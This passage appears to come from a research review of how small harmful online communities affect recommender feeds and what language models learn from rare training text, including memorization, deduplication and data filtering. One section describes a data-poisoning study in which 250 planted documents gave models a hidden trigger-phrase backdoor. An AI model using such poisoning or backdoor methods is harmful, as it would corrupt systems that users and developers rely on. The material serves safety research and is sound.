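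The researchers also varied the age, gender or location that accounts with the same personality showed to X. Averaged across all accounts, these changes had almost no effect. For particular personalities, however, they increased some kinds of content and reduced others, with about twice as many statistically significant effects as chance would produce. This is good evidence that the effects differed between personalities, but roughly half of the significant effects could still be due to chance.

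### The amplification paradox

Audits that follow recommendations blindly drift toward extreme content, but real users mostly don't. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues call this mismatch the amplification paradox. In 2023 they built a simulation to show that the same recommender can produce both results. The simulation has 600 users and 600 videos in five political categories, including 75 far-right videos. To recommend a video to a user, the program finds the ten users with the most similar histories and scores each video by how many of those ten watched it, giving more weight to the closest matches.

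In the first test, simulated users clicked on recommendations at random. For those who started with one far-right video, the far-right share of recommendations rose from about 13% to 17% over 20 steps. In the second test, users chose according to their tastes. On average, they watched less far-left and far-right content than they would have picked from the whole catalog without a recommender, even when they started out liking such content.

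The effect depends on how niche a subject is rather than how extreme it is, so Japanese carpentry would show the same pattern. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues tested only one set of parameters, and they compare their model to an existence proof, which shows that something can happen but not how often. The users in their model also have fixed tastes, whereas the Facebook team's model lets preferences drift.

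The baseline is a bigger problem when studying small harmful communities, because it assumes that people could choose from the entire catalog. A teenager who would respond strongly to pro-eating-disorder posts may never have heard of them. If a feed shows them to her, it has greatly changed what she sees, even though the posts would count as de-amplified under this measure if she watched fewer than she would have picked from the full catalog.

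### Automated accounts that begin as real people

In *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2024) used counterfactual bots to study the same question on YouTube itself. These bots are automated accounts that first copy a real person's viewing history and then follow recommendations instead of the person's later choices. Two of the three researchers behind the simulation also worked on this study.

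The team took 125 viewing histories, each 120 videos long, from a panel of American desktop users. Of these, 93 came from heavy viewers of far-right videos, a group that made up only about 1% of all the panel's histories. For each history, four accounts watched the same first 60 videos, so YouTube had the same information about each account. One account then watched the 60 videos the person had actually watched next. Of the other three, one took the top suggestion beside each video, one took a random suggestion from the same list, and one took a random suggestion from the homepage.

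The accounts that followed recommendations ended up with videos that were less partisan than those of the account that copied the person. This gap grew by 0.002 to 0.003 on the team's partisanship scale for each extra far-right video among the person's first 60, so 20 extra videos widened it by half to three quarters of a standard deviation.

This experiment provides much better evidence than an audit with an invented history, and it deliberately includes rare users. But the person whose choices the control account copied had been using YouTube with recommendations switched on. Some of the 60 later videos may have come from recommendations, and the person may have discovered some of the channels through earlier ones. The experiment therefore compares following recommendations blindly with using YouTube normally. It can't show what the person would have watched if YouTube had never recommended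 anything.

The results also apply to political videos on YouTube after 2019, when the company changed its recommender to reduce borderline content. The accounts compressed months of viewing into two or three days, and the team scored whole channels rather than individual videos. We can't infer from these results how the recommender treats self-harm videos, which YouTube may handle differently.

A second experiment measured how quickly YouTube's recommendations change when an account's viewing changes. Accounts watched 30 far-right videos and then videos from a moderate person's history. Far-right recommendations disappeared from the sidebar after 30 to 40 moderate videos, but a few remained on the homepage after 90. The homepage adjusted more slowly when the accounts had first watched 120 far-right videos. A similar delay would fit the accounts of some adults interviewed by Ofcom, who said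 that harmful posts kept appearing after they had stopped looking for them. For someone trying to recover, the homepage matters more than the average because it appears before they have chosen anything.

### When a small group affects everyone's ranking

The paradox depends on collaborative filtering, which keeps niche material away from most users because they show little interest in it. A ranking that rewards engagement across all users can instead promote such material. *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025) describes an experiment in which people with more extreme political views were more likely to engage actively with news items. Rewarding that engagement moved extreme items up the ranking, and clicks on them rose by about 20% among both left- and right-leaning participants.

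Users who react more often have more influence. If 5% of users react ten times as often as the rest, they supply about a third of all reactions. The experiment concerned political news, but a pro-eating-disorder group whose members like every post could gain influence in the same way, unless the platform limited those posts for other reasons.

Platforms could learn more about such effects from the partly random choices many recommenders already make among promising items. *Estimating Causal Effects from Data Generated by Stochastic Algorithms* (2026) proposes recording each item shown, an alternative the program could have shown, and the relative chance of each. If a random draw gave a dieting video and a cooking video equal chances of appearing, the user's existing interest in dieting can't explain which one appeared. Comparing what many such users did next would show the dieting video's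 effect. The method reveals little once a feed has narrowed so far that every candidate is a dieting video.

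## Rare documents in pretraining: how few examples a language model needs

In the invented store, 40 shared buyers out of ten million customers were enough to link two products. The comparable figure for a language model is the number of documents it needs in its training data to learn a pattern. In one set of experiments, models learned an artificial behavior from 250 documents, even when the training data contained hundreds of billions of words. But models also give poor answers about facts that only a few pages mention. Both findings are relevant to what models learn from small harmful communities, whose writing makes up a tiny share of the web.

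### Why an accurate learner keeps one-off examples

Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, gave a mathematical reason for programs to learn examples that look useless. His model treats data as a mixture of many small subpopulations. Photographs labeled "bird", for instance, include many species, shot close up, in foliage or against the sky. A few of these kinds are common, while the many others, called the long tail, each occur very few times. Some kinds will appear exactly once in a training set.

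Remembering the first example of a kind helps if that kind makes up about one in *n* of all the data, because more examples like it will turn up later. If the kind is far rarer, remembering it gains almost nothing. A learner can't tell from a single example which case applies, so if it ignores all unusual examples to avoid the useless ones, it also loses the useful ones.

Feldman proved a lower bound on what this costs:

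learner's error ≥ lowest possible error + *τ*₁ × (expected number of one-off training examples that the learner still gets wrong)

*τ*₁ = E[*α*² × (1 − *α*)^(*n*−1)] / E[*α* × (1 − *α*)^(*n*−1)]

Here *α* is a subpopulation's share of all the data, and E is an average over the shares that subpopulations might have. The denominator reflects the chance that a subpopulation turns up exactly once in *n* examples. The extra *α* in the numerator is the chance that the next example also comes from that subpopulation. So *τ*₁ is the expected share of a subpopulation that we have seen exactly once.

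Feldman works through a case with 50,000 training examples drawn from 50,000 kinds, where the second most common kind is half as common as the first, the third is a third as common, and so on. About 17% of the examples are the only one of their kind in the training set, and each of these that the learner gets wrong adds 0.47/50,000 to its error. A learner that guessed among ten labels would get 90% of them wrong, which adds about 7 percentage points (0.17 × 0.9 × 0.47) to a lowest possible error of about 15%.

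The formula does not depend on what the subpopulation is. For accuracy, learning the habits of a self-harm forum is therefore as useful as learning those of a birdwatching club with the same number of posts. But the theory concerns classifiers, not programs that generate text. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail*, a 2025 survey, reports support for the theory in image and text experiments but cautions that such theoretical settings may not generalize to more typical datasets.

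Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, tested the theory on image classifiers. They defined how far a program has memorized an example as:

memorization = P(correct on the example, if trained with it) − P(correct on the example, if trained without it)

Feldman and Zhang trained 2,000 classifiers on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs, giving each a random 70% of the images. For every image, they compared the classifiers trained on it with those that weren't. This avoided retraining a classifier once for every image, which would have taken far too long.

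About 32% of the training images had a memorization score of at least 0.3. Removing them lowered accuracy by 3.4 points, compared with 2.6 points for removing the same number at random. The effect on particular test images was much larger. Feldman and Zhang found 1,298 test images that each depended heavily on one memorized training image. In CIFAR-100, a dataset of small images, removing the most influential memorized images lowered accuracy only from 76% to 74% overall, but from 72% to 45% on the test images that depended on them. Some of the paired training and test images were near-duplicates, which exaggerates the benefit of memorization, but most were only similar.

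### The 250-document experiment

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and other institutions tested how many documents it takes to change a language model's behavior. They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and planted 100, 250 or 500 documents at random places in the training data. These documents taught the model to write gibberish after a trigger phrase and to behave normally otherwise.

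Souly and colleagues followed the common rule of training on about 20 tokens per parameter, where a token is a word or part of a word. The larger models therefore trained on more text, and the 250 documents made up a much smaller share of the largest model's data than of the smallest's.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Share from the 250 documents |
|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% |
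| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% |

Models of every size tested learned the planted behavior from 250 documents, but none learned it from 100. The researchers measured the behavior by how much less predictable a model's text became after the trigger. An increase of 50 on their scale meant noticeably degraded text, and by the end of training the increases exceeded 200. Halving or doubling the clean data for the two smaller model sizes made little difference. The models also learned the behavior at similar points in training, after being trained on about the same number of planted documents.

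A plausible reason is that ordinary text almost never shows the trigger phrase followed by normal writing. If the phrase appears only in the planted documents, adding a billion clean ones provides no such examples. Clean text can still weaken the behavior indirectly. In a second experiment, which taught a model to switch from English to German, the behavior faded slowly when training continued on clean data alone.

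The number of examples a model needs can also vary. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) reports a similar test in fine-tuning, where a model needed about 500 examples to learn to answer "Michael" in German. That minimum appeared to depend on the batch size, the number of examples the model processes before each update to its weights. Adding enough clean data weakened the behavior when there were 500 examples, but with 1,500 it still appeared after the researchers added 400,000 clean examples.

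Souly and colleagues also chose a simple behavior and did not test whether it would survive the later training that turns a model into a chatbot. They describe earlier findings on that question as inconclusive.

### A forum is not a trigger phrase

Small communities easily write as much text as the 250 documents contained, which was about 420,000 tokens. The 5,372 people who reported their weight on the Reddit forum that Feldhege and colleagues studied would have matched that total with one 80-token post each. So a model may still learn from a harmful forum that makes up only a small share of the web.

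But the planted documents were far more consistent than a forum, because they always paired the same unusual phrase with the same response. Forum members disagree, joke, relapse and recover, and they use words that also appear in medical advice, news reports and recovery groups. Suppose a distressed sentence appears in 250 forum posts that encourage starvation and in 10,000 pages that urge the writer to get help. Most of the examples would then pair the sentence with a helpful response, and a model that copied those proportions would give the harmful continuation about 2% of the time.

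*Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (Gu, Lyu et al., 2025) shows that a model can fail to learn facts that appear many times in its training data. The researchers mixed invented biographies into web text and tested whether models could recall facts such as a person's birthplace. A model with 70 million parameters learned almost nothing from 320,000 biographies that made up 20% of its data, even though each one appeared about 3,000 times during training. Accuracy began to rise steadily only when the biographies made up more than about 30% of the data.

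Gu and colleagues explain that a model with limited capacity stores whatever most reduces its overall error. When the biographies fall below a certain share of the data, storing other information reduces error more. This threshold is lower for larger models. Keeping only some of the biographies also helped the model learn those that remained, because it saw each one more often.

This result is compatible with the 250-document experiment. The planted documents taught a single rule, which takes little capacity, whereas the biographies contained 1.6 million separate facts, five for each of 320,000 people. Most life stories of people in a harmful community probably resemble the biographies, but the community's slogans and stock replies are closer to the single rule. A model could therefore learn how the group answers a newcomer while retaining almost nothing about its members. Neither study tested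 this on a real community's posts.

### Copies, near-copies and paraphrases

Slogans and lists of rules also get reposted, and repetition makes a model more likely to reproduce a text word for word. *Hubble* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025) measured this by inserting book passages, invented biographies and test questions into training data up to 256 times each. It randomized how often each text appeared, so differences in how memorable the texts were can't explain the result.

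More copies led to more memorization, and a model with 8 billion parameters needed fewer copies than one with 1 billion. Copies that appeared only in the first quarter of training were no longer memorized by the end, while copies that appeared only in the last quarter were memorized more than copies spread throughout.

Wei and colleagues also found that models memorized texts less strongly when the same number of copies appeared in 500 billion tokens rather than 100 billion. This seems to conflict with the finding that the size of the clean data hardly matters. One possible explanation is that the 250 documents were all examples of the same rule and pushed the result far above the threshold for success, so some weakening would not have caused a failure. Wei and colleagues measured partial memorization of many separate texts, where a small loss is easier to see.

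A few copies usually have little effect. In *Train Once, Answer All*, Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) put test questions and their answers into the training data of a 1.5-billion-parameter model. Four copies raised its score on those questions by about one percentage point, and 144 copies raised it by 19 points. *Position* (2025), a paper on privacy, argues that researchers have overstated the danger of models reciting pretraining data, especially text that appeared fewer than four times. *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models* (2026) compared models trained on particular code samples with models that weren't, and found that this training led models to reproduce only 0.3–1.0% of the samples nearly word for word.

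Developers can reduce recitation by deleting duplicates before training. *Merlin* (2026) cites research in which this cut word-for-word memorization about tenfold. It also cites a finding that near-copies contribute about 0.8 times as much to memorization as exact copies, so a program that deletes only exact copies leaves much of the memorization. *Predicting Memorization Before Fine-Tuning Language Models* (2026) similarly finds that a text's overlap with the rest of the data helps determine whether a model memorizes it.

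In one test, Bordt and Pawelczyk's model completed 74.4% of the passages word for word, although none had appeared verbatim in its training data. They had devoted 1.1 billion tokens of the training data to that test, so the figure doesn't show how often this happens with ordinary text. Still, the result shows that a model can recite a passage even when a search of its training data finds no exact match.

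Developers can also change the training method. *Apertus* (2025) describes models trained with some tokens left out of the error calculation, so that the model is never trained on every token of a passage. Neither of the two models tested reproduced book passages inserted into the training data, even after 128 exposures.

However, a community's outlook doesn't depend on exact wording. Wei and colleagues trained another model on reworded versions of the biographies. At high repetition, the larger model recalled personal details from a name alone better than the one that had seen identical copies. If the same holds for forum posts, deleting copies will make a model less likely to recite a forum's list of rules but may do little about advice that hundreds of members give in their own words.

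### Rare facts that models fail to produce

There is also good evidence that models handle rare material badly. *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (Kandpal, Deng and colleagues, 2022) counted, for each of a set of trivia questions, the training documents that mentioned both the question's subject and its answer. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25% of questions correctly when there were around ten such documents, and more than 55% when there were 10,000.

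On a similar set of questions, people who could read the relevant text did best on the rare ones, so the rare questions were not simply harder. Kandpal and colleagues also retrained a smaller model without the documents relevant to selected questions. Its accuracy fell sharply on questions that had originally had many relevant documents but barely changed on those with few, most of which the model had already been getting wrong.

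This is somewhat reassuring about precise information that only a small forum contains, but less so about the forum's attitudes, since a model that can't name the forum's founder may still answer in the forum's tone. Poor recall can also cause harm. According to *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026), models asked about rare topics often give fluent but false answers instead of expressing uncertainty. Someone who asks about an uncommon complication of an eating disorder could get confident, invented reassurance.

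Rare material can also disappear when models learn from text written by other models. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) found that training indiscriminately on generated text makes the tails of the original distribution vanish. *RAG Collapse* (2026) explains the cause with a die. Ten rolls of a fair die have about a 16% chance of including no 2s. When that happens, reweighting the die to match the rolls means it can never produce a 2.

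A rare pattern in text can disappear by chance when one model is trained on another's output. If a model produces the pattern in one document per 10,000 on average, and generates 10,000 documents to train the next one, there is a 37% chance that none of them will contain it. Chance can also make the pattern more common, but once it reaches zero, it can't return without new data. *A Tale of Tails* (2024) describes a second cause of loss, in which a model may be unable to represent the original data accurately even with plenty of examples.

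Developers shouldn't rely on this process to remove harmful patterns. It would also remove rare recovery advice, and it depends on whether they keep the original data. *Technohybridism* (2026) cites research showing that models can avoid collapse when generated text is added to human writing instead of replacing it. The harmful forum's posts would then stay in the training data with everything else.

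### Stored, but hard to bring out

A model may fail to produce something because it never learned it, or because the question didn't prompt the model to recall it. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) separated these explanations using 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and 13 language models. To test whether a model had stored a fact, they gave it the original passage up to the fact and asked it to continue the passage or answer a question. To test recall, they asked about the fact without the passage.

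The table shows the results for Google's Gemini 3 Pro when it answered without reasoning first. "Rare" facts came from the least-visited fifth of the Wikipedia pages and "popular" ones from the most-visited fifth.

| | Popular facts | Rare facts |
|---|---|---|
| Stored | 99.5% | 94.5% |
| Recalled, of those stored | 84.6% | 63.3% |

The model had stored nearly all the rare facts but could not recall more than a third of them. The recall test was stricter, since the model had to answer four questions correctly, whereas passing either of two tests counted as storage. That exaggerates the drop from storage to recall for both rare and popular facts, but it doesn't easily explain why the drop was so much larger for rare ones. Letting the model reason before answering improved its recall of rare facts by 20 points and of popular ones by 11.

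A prompt doesn't have to match the source word for word. Calderon and colleagues found that rephrasing a question made no significant difference, while supplying the surrounding passage or reversing the direction of the question did. Similarly, Wei and colleagues found that the larger model could fill in a missing detail with nearly 100% accuracy after only 16 copies when given most of a biography, but did much worse when given only the name.

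In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) tested 14 models on 200 books and found that most had not memorized most of the books. But Meta's Llama 3.1 70B reproduced nearly all of the first Harry Potter novel when given its opening words. That novel is common on the web, but the result shows how much text a short, well-matched prompt can extract from a model that seldom reproduces books.

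The same distinction can reconcile the evidence on small communities. Suppose a collection of a billion documents includes 1,000 from a harmful forum, and a model reproduces the proportions in its data exactly.

| What the prompt contains | Matching forum documents | Matching documents elsewhere | Forum's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1,000 | 999,999,000 | 0.0001% |
| An everyday complaint about one's body | 500 | 499,500 | 0.1% |
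| The complaint in the forum's slang | 400 | 1,600 | 20% |
| The slang, in the layout of a forum thread | 300 | 100 | 75% |

The model writes like a member of the forum in one of every million documents it generates without a prompt, but it does so three times out of four when the prompt closely resembles a thread.

The forum's own members, and others who have picked up its language, are the most likely to write such a prompt, so they would receive most of the harmful replies. The patients in the TikTok studies similarly received most of the toxic videos, though because of their viewing history rather than the wording of a message.

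Real models are more complicated than this example. A small model may not have learned the forum's habits at all, and later training usually steers a chatbot away from such replies. Developers can also filter out the forum's documents before pretraining, although filters make mistakes.

Testing with ordinary prompts is unlikely to reveal any harmful behavior that remains. If one prompt in a million resembles a forum thread and three quarters of those get a harmful reply, a random sample of 100,000 prompts has only about a 7% chance of producing a harmful reply. A chatbot that handles a billion prompts daily would give about 750 such replies a day. A tester who knew how the forum's members write could probably find the problem with a few prompts.

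## Removing harmful material before training: experiments on text and images

A developer who doesn't want a chatbot to write like a member of a harmful forum can delete the forum's pages before training. Deletion works well against specialist knowledge, because a model can't easily work out facts it never saw. It works less well against a tone or a readiness to go along with harmful requests. Image generators still make unsafe pictures after a filter has removed every unsafe picture it could find in their training data.

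### How filters work

The simplest filters are blocklists. A site blocklist removes every page from certain web addresses, and a word blocklist removes every page that contains certain terms. Both take little computation because a program only checks text against a list, but they ignore context. A document classifier is a small model that estimates the probability that a page is unwanted. The developer sets a threshold and removes every page that scores above it.

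O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, combined a word list with a classifier to remove biology that might help someone build a weapon. They used a language model to extract technical terms from about 15,000 papers on such subjects and built a list of 6,178 terms. Documents containing at least two of these terms went to the classifier. In the data for the final stage of training, the word list alone removed 9.4% of documents. Adding the classifier reduced this to 5.0% at a classifier threshold of about 1% and 2.0% at a threshold of 50%.

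A 1% threshold removes many pages that are probably harmless. That can make sense when missing a harmful page is much worse than losing a good one, but the losses can be large. In the main collection of web pages, the word list flagged 8.4% of documents, and the classifier gave only about a ninth of those a probability of being harmful above 50%. If the classifier was right, a developer who used the word list alone would delete about eight harmless pages for every harmful one.

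In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) scored web pages from 0 to 5 for harm of any kind, keeping the higher of two classifiers' scores. If each classifier caught 80% of harmful pages and wrongly flagged 2% of harmless ones, and their mistakes were unrelated, keeping the higher score would catch 96% of harmful pages but wrongly flag about 4% of harmless ones.

A filter can also work on single tokens. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) tests two versions. In loss masking, the flagged tokens stay in the model's input, but the model isn't trained to predict them. In removal, the model isn't trained to predict them either, and a blank marker replaces them in the input. Filtering at this scale is useful because unwanted material often appears in otherwise ordinary documents. For example, OpenAI's early model GPT-2 learned some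 French from phrases scattered through English documents. A document filter could have prevented this only by deleting all of those documents.

Rathi and Radford tried to remove a model's knowledge of medicine while keeping its knowledge of biology, a neighboring subject. They tested thresholds that removed between 3% and 50% of all tokens. For any given loss of medical knowledge, filtering individual tokens damaged the model's knowledge of biology less than removing whole documents did.

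### Removing specialist knowledge

O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, with and without filtering. They then tested the models with multiple-choice questions about the kind of biology they had removed. Someone could score 46% on the standard test by always picking the longest answer, so the researchers dropped the questions that three other models could answer from the choices alone. In a second version, they presented each answer separately and checked which one the model gave the highest probability.

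| | No filter | Word list throughout | Word list, with classifier in the final stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 43.0% | 35.4% | 34.0% |
| Choices hidden | 36.3% | 24.4% | 26.8% |
| General knowledge | 44.9% | 43.2% | 44.8% |

Guessing would score 25%, so the filtered models showed almost no knowledge on the harder version. The unfiltered model scored only 11 points above chance, so it's unclear how well filtering would work on a much more capable model. The filtered models also resisted relearning the missing material better than the alternatives did when the researchers retrained them on 305 million tokens of it. But they could still use a passage containing the answer when it was included in the prompt. A filtered chatbot with web search could therefore find and use material that its developer had removed from the training data.

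Rathi and Radford measured how much medical knowledge their filters removed by asking how far back they had set the model:

slowdown = compute used to train the filtered model / compute with which an unfiltered model predicts medical text equally well

For the largest models, with 1.8 billion parameters, document filtering slowed the learning of medical text by a factor of about 30, and token removal slowed it by a factor of over 7,000. The model trained with token removal therefore predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model trained with less than a seven-thousandth of the compute. It also scored about as well as chance on two sets of medical exam questions. This is better evidence than the slowdown, because token removal directly targets the prediction of medical words. Both filters had larger effects on larger models.

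When Rathi and Radford trained models to refuse medical questions, the models with token filtering learned this better than the unfiltered one. For medicine, this contradicts some researchers' earlier worry that a model has to know a subject to decline questions about it.

### Removing a tone or a willingness

The results for toxic text look quite different. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained models with about a billion parameters on the same cleaned web text plus varying amounts of posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse. The 4chan share ranged from 0% to 25% in steps of five percentage points, and they trained each version twice. An automated tool scored the toxicity of each model's replies from 0 to 100.

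The team also tried several ways to make the finished models less toxic. One was steering, which finds the parts of the network whose activity best separates toxic from harmless text and shifts that activity away from the toxic side as the model writes. The table shows average toxicity on one of two sets of 3,000 prompts.

| Correction after pretraining | Clean text only | With 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|
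| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| An instruction to be respectful | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Fine-tuning on example replies | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| Training on pairs of better and worse replies | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

The 4chan model started out worse and ended up better after every correction. Li and colleagues explain this by how a network stores concepts. It represents each as a direction in a space of numbers, and when there are more concepts than dimensions, some directions must overlap. They define the entanglement of concept *i* as its largest overlap with any other:

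entanglement(*i*) = max |*v*ᵢ · *v*ⱼ| over all *j* ≠ *i*

Each *v* is a direction of length 1, so the result ranges from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (complete overlap). In a toy network with 12 patterns and only four dimensions, a rare pattern became less entangled as the researchers added examples of it. If the same happens with toxicity, a model trained on many examples of it can suppress it without disturbing much else.

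The evidence for this in the larger models is weaker. Simple classifiers applied to the network's activity recognized toxic text only about one percentage point more accurately, on average, in a model trained with 4chan posts than in the clean model. Strong steering also degraded the 4chan model's ordinary writing more than the clean model's. It is fairer to compare the clean model under strong steering with the 4chan model under medium steering, since the two had lost about the same amount of general ability. On the first set of prompts, the clean model's toxicity score was 19.8 and the 4chan model's was 8.2, but on the second set the scores were 13.3 and 14.3, so the 4chan data gave no advantage there. The results from training on pairs of replies are more convincing, because the 4chan model ended up less toxic than the clean one on both sets.

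Ten percent is also an enormous share, some two billion tokens of abuse, whereas a pro-eating-disorder forum might supply a few million. The smallest nonzero share Li and colleagues tried was 5%, so a developer can't use their results to decide whether to keep a small forum's posts. Anyone who can download a model trained this way can also switch off the steering and use the more toxic version.

Maini and colleagues mostly rewrote harmful pages instead of deleting them, using a language model to turn them into text that explains the danger. For example, a page showing a postcard of a lynching became a conversation in which a parent explains the picture to a child. The worst pages became dialogues in which an assistant declines a request, and then essays on the ethics of the subject. They also inserted a warning tag into harmful passages so the finished model could avoid continuations that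 seemed likely to lead to the tag. Together, these changes cut the success rate of harmful requests from 38.8% to 8.4% in a model with 1.7 billion parameters.

That is a large improvement, but deletion may have contributed little to it. A follow-up, *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026), trained three models on safe pages and added the rewritten pages and refusals after 0%, 20% or 60% of training. A fourth model was trained only on safe pages throughout. It was the least safe of the four in ordinary text generation, before any chatbot training. This suggests that deletion alone does less than deletion followed by rewriting. The ranking covers only these four schedules, so it doesn't show that deletion is worse than leaving everything in.

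O'Brien and colleagues retested two of Maini's models, a baseline and one trained on data filtered to remove toxic and harmful text. The filtered model resisted harmful retraining only slightly better than the baseline. Harmful answers were much easier to get from it with a prompt that contained several examples of compliance.

To reconcile this with their success in biology, O'Brien and colleagues hypothesize that filtering affects knowledge and propensities differently. In their account, a model can learn a precise scientific fact only from the small number of documents that contain it. Rudeness, or going along with a bad request, requires no precise facts, so a model can pick it up from almost anywhere. The two sets of models differed in size, filters and tests as well as in what the filters removed, so one of those other differences could explain the results.

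### Self-harm text holds both know-how and attitude

Self-harm and pro-eating-disorder forums contain practical instructions, including advice on hiding an illness from family and doctors. If O'Brien's hypothesis is right, a filter could remove these instructions. But the biology papers were easier to filter in one respect, because they were highly specialized and full of terms that seldom appear elsewhere. Dangerous facts about the body also appear in textbooks, first-aid pages and medicine leaflets, so a developer who wanted a model to be ignorant of them would have to remove those as well.

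Rathi and Radford used token filtering to remove medical content from a model's training data, with medicine as a stand-in for dangerous subjects. On health questions that people commonly search for, another language model judged the filtered model's answers to be about a tenth as correct as the unfiltered model's. Someone who asked the filtered model whether a symptom of an eating disorder needs urgent care would be in more danger than someone who asked the unfiltered one.

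Deleting the forums, however, would probably not remove their attitudes from a model. Praise for thinness, admiration for willpower and warm encouragement to keep going are all common on the ordinary web, and a model can combine them without having read a single forum post.

A forum's slang expresses an attitude, but the link between a coded phrase and the group's usual reply is as rare and specific as any fact in virology. Filtering might well break that link, and with it a model's tendency to answer like a forum member when someone uses the slang. But a chatbot that has never seen the slang may also miss that a user is in trouble. In the experiments by Li and colleagues, models became better at recognizing toxic text as the share of 4chan posts in their training data rose. Training on pages rewritten to explain what the phrases mean and why they are worrying might avoid both problems, but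 none of these experiments tried this with eating-disorder text.

The filter would also have to be very thorough. A filter that catches 98% of a forum's 100,000 posts leaves 2,000 in the training data, eight times as many as in the 250-document experiment, although forum posts are less uniform than the documents in that experiment. Deleting the other 98,000 would still help somewhat, since the model could no longer memorize their wording.

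### What filters lose and what they miss

In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) examined four pretraining filters and three guardrails, which are programs that check the messages to and from a finished chatbot. They ran all seven on sentences from about 100,000 English web pages and looked at the sentences that mention people's gender or region of origin.

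Three of the filters look for slurs or hateful and toxic language. The fourth is a blocklist that removes anything containing a listed sexual word. Developers have used it to clean well-known training collections. The table gives the share of sentences that five of the seven systems flagged.

| System | Mentions of cisgender people | Mentions of transgender people |
|---|---|---|
| Blocklist of sexual words | 48.5% | 76.8% |
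| Guardrail from Meta | 21.5% | 38.1% |
| Guardrail MD-Judge | 33.0% | 48.1% |
| Guardrail from Alibaba | 43.6% | 68.3% |
| Blocklist of slurs | 5.7% | 3.5% |

These rates are high because the comparison used only sentences that at least one filter had already flagged, so they don't mean that the sexual-word list removes three quarters of everything written about transgender people. The gap between the columns is more informative, and it appears in four systems from different developers. The slur list shows the reverse gap because it contains no terms for transgender people.

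The gap was largest for Central Americans. Meta's guardrail flagged 95.9% of the sentences that mention them, compared with 26.2% for other regions. The sexual-word list flagged 99.3% of them, but two of the toxicity filters flagged very few. The audit included any region with at least 50 sentences, so a few repetitive websites could have produced a figure this extreme.

Two linguistics students then read 500 of the sentences and decided which they would remove. They would have kept 88.5% of those that a filter had flagged and 91.3% of those that a guardrail had flagged. These figures probably overstate the usual error rate, because the researchers deliberately chose many sentences on which the systems disagreed. The students also agreed with each other only moderately, after correcting for chance.

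Such blocklists can also remove health information that people need. Stranisci and colleagues cite earlier work showing that the lists remove writing by sex educators and sex workers, along with harmless mentions of body parts. Harm-reduction advice, meant to make a dangerous habit less dangerous for people who haven't stopped, is especially likely to be removed because it has to name the habit. Recovery pages for eating disorders share most of their vocabulary with pages that encourage the illness.

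In one test, the word list in O'Brien and colleagues' biology filter caught 98% of the papers they were looking for. Judging from their published precision and accuracy, it also flagged more than half of the other documents, many of which were about ordinary biology. If a word list for eating disorders performed the same way, and the web contained 1,000 harmful pages and 20,000 recovery, medical and news pages on the subject, the list would delete 980 harmful pages and more than 10,000 useful ones.

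The same filters miss many unsafe sentences. Stranisci and colleagues collected 257,210 sentences that none of the four filters had flagged, and each guardrail judged between 3,921 and 10,800 of them unsafe. Many of these involved private information or copyright, which the filters don't look for. But MD-Judge flagged 2,948 sentences under toxicity and the portrayal of groups, which three of the four filters are supposed to cover.

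None of the four mainly targets self-harm or eating disorders. A post that affectionately urges a friend to eat less would probably pass all of them because it contains no slurs, sexual words or hostility, though at least one might block a blunt page by a sexual health nurse.

### Image generators trained on measured shares of unsafe pictures

Text experiments have mostly compared a filtered collection with an unfiltered one. In *No Safe Dose*, Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) varied the share of unsafe pictures in steps and measured what the resulting image generators produced. They started with 7.94 million captioned pictures, most or all of them made by other image generators. An automated judge labeled 96,000 of these, or 1.2%, as unsafe, in nine categories that include nudity, violence, weapons and self-harm. The researchers removed all the unsafe pictures for one model and added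 copies of them for others.

Each model had 1.2 billion parameters and the same training schedule. After training, each model produced 10,000 pictures, 1,000 from safe prompts and 9,000 from adversarial prompts, which are meant to draw out unsafe pictures. The last two columns below are calculated from the published rates, the final one after subtracting the 16.6% rate for the model trained on no unsafe pictures.

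| Unsafe share in training | Unsafe output, all prompts | Safe prompts only | Adversarial prompts only | Output ÷ training share | Added output ÷ training share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 16.6% | 1.2% | 18.3% | undefined | – |
| 1.2% | 20.6% | 0.9% | 22.8% | 17 | 3.3 |
| 5% | 25.5% | 1.0% | 28.2% | 5.1 | 1.8 |
| 9.6% | 26.4% | 0.5% | 29.2% | 2.8 | 1.0 |

When 1.2% of the training pictures were unsafe, 20.6% of the model's outputs were unsafe, which Friedrich and colleagues describe as a 17-fold amplification. But most of that 20.6% would have appeared without any unsafe training pictures. The unsafe pictures added about four percentage points, or 3.3 times their share of the data.

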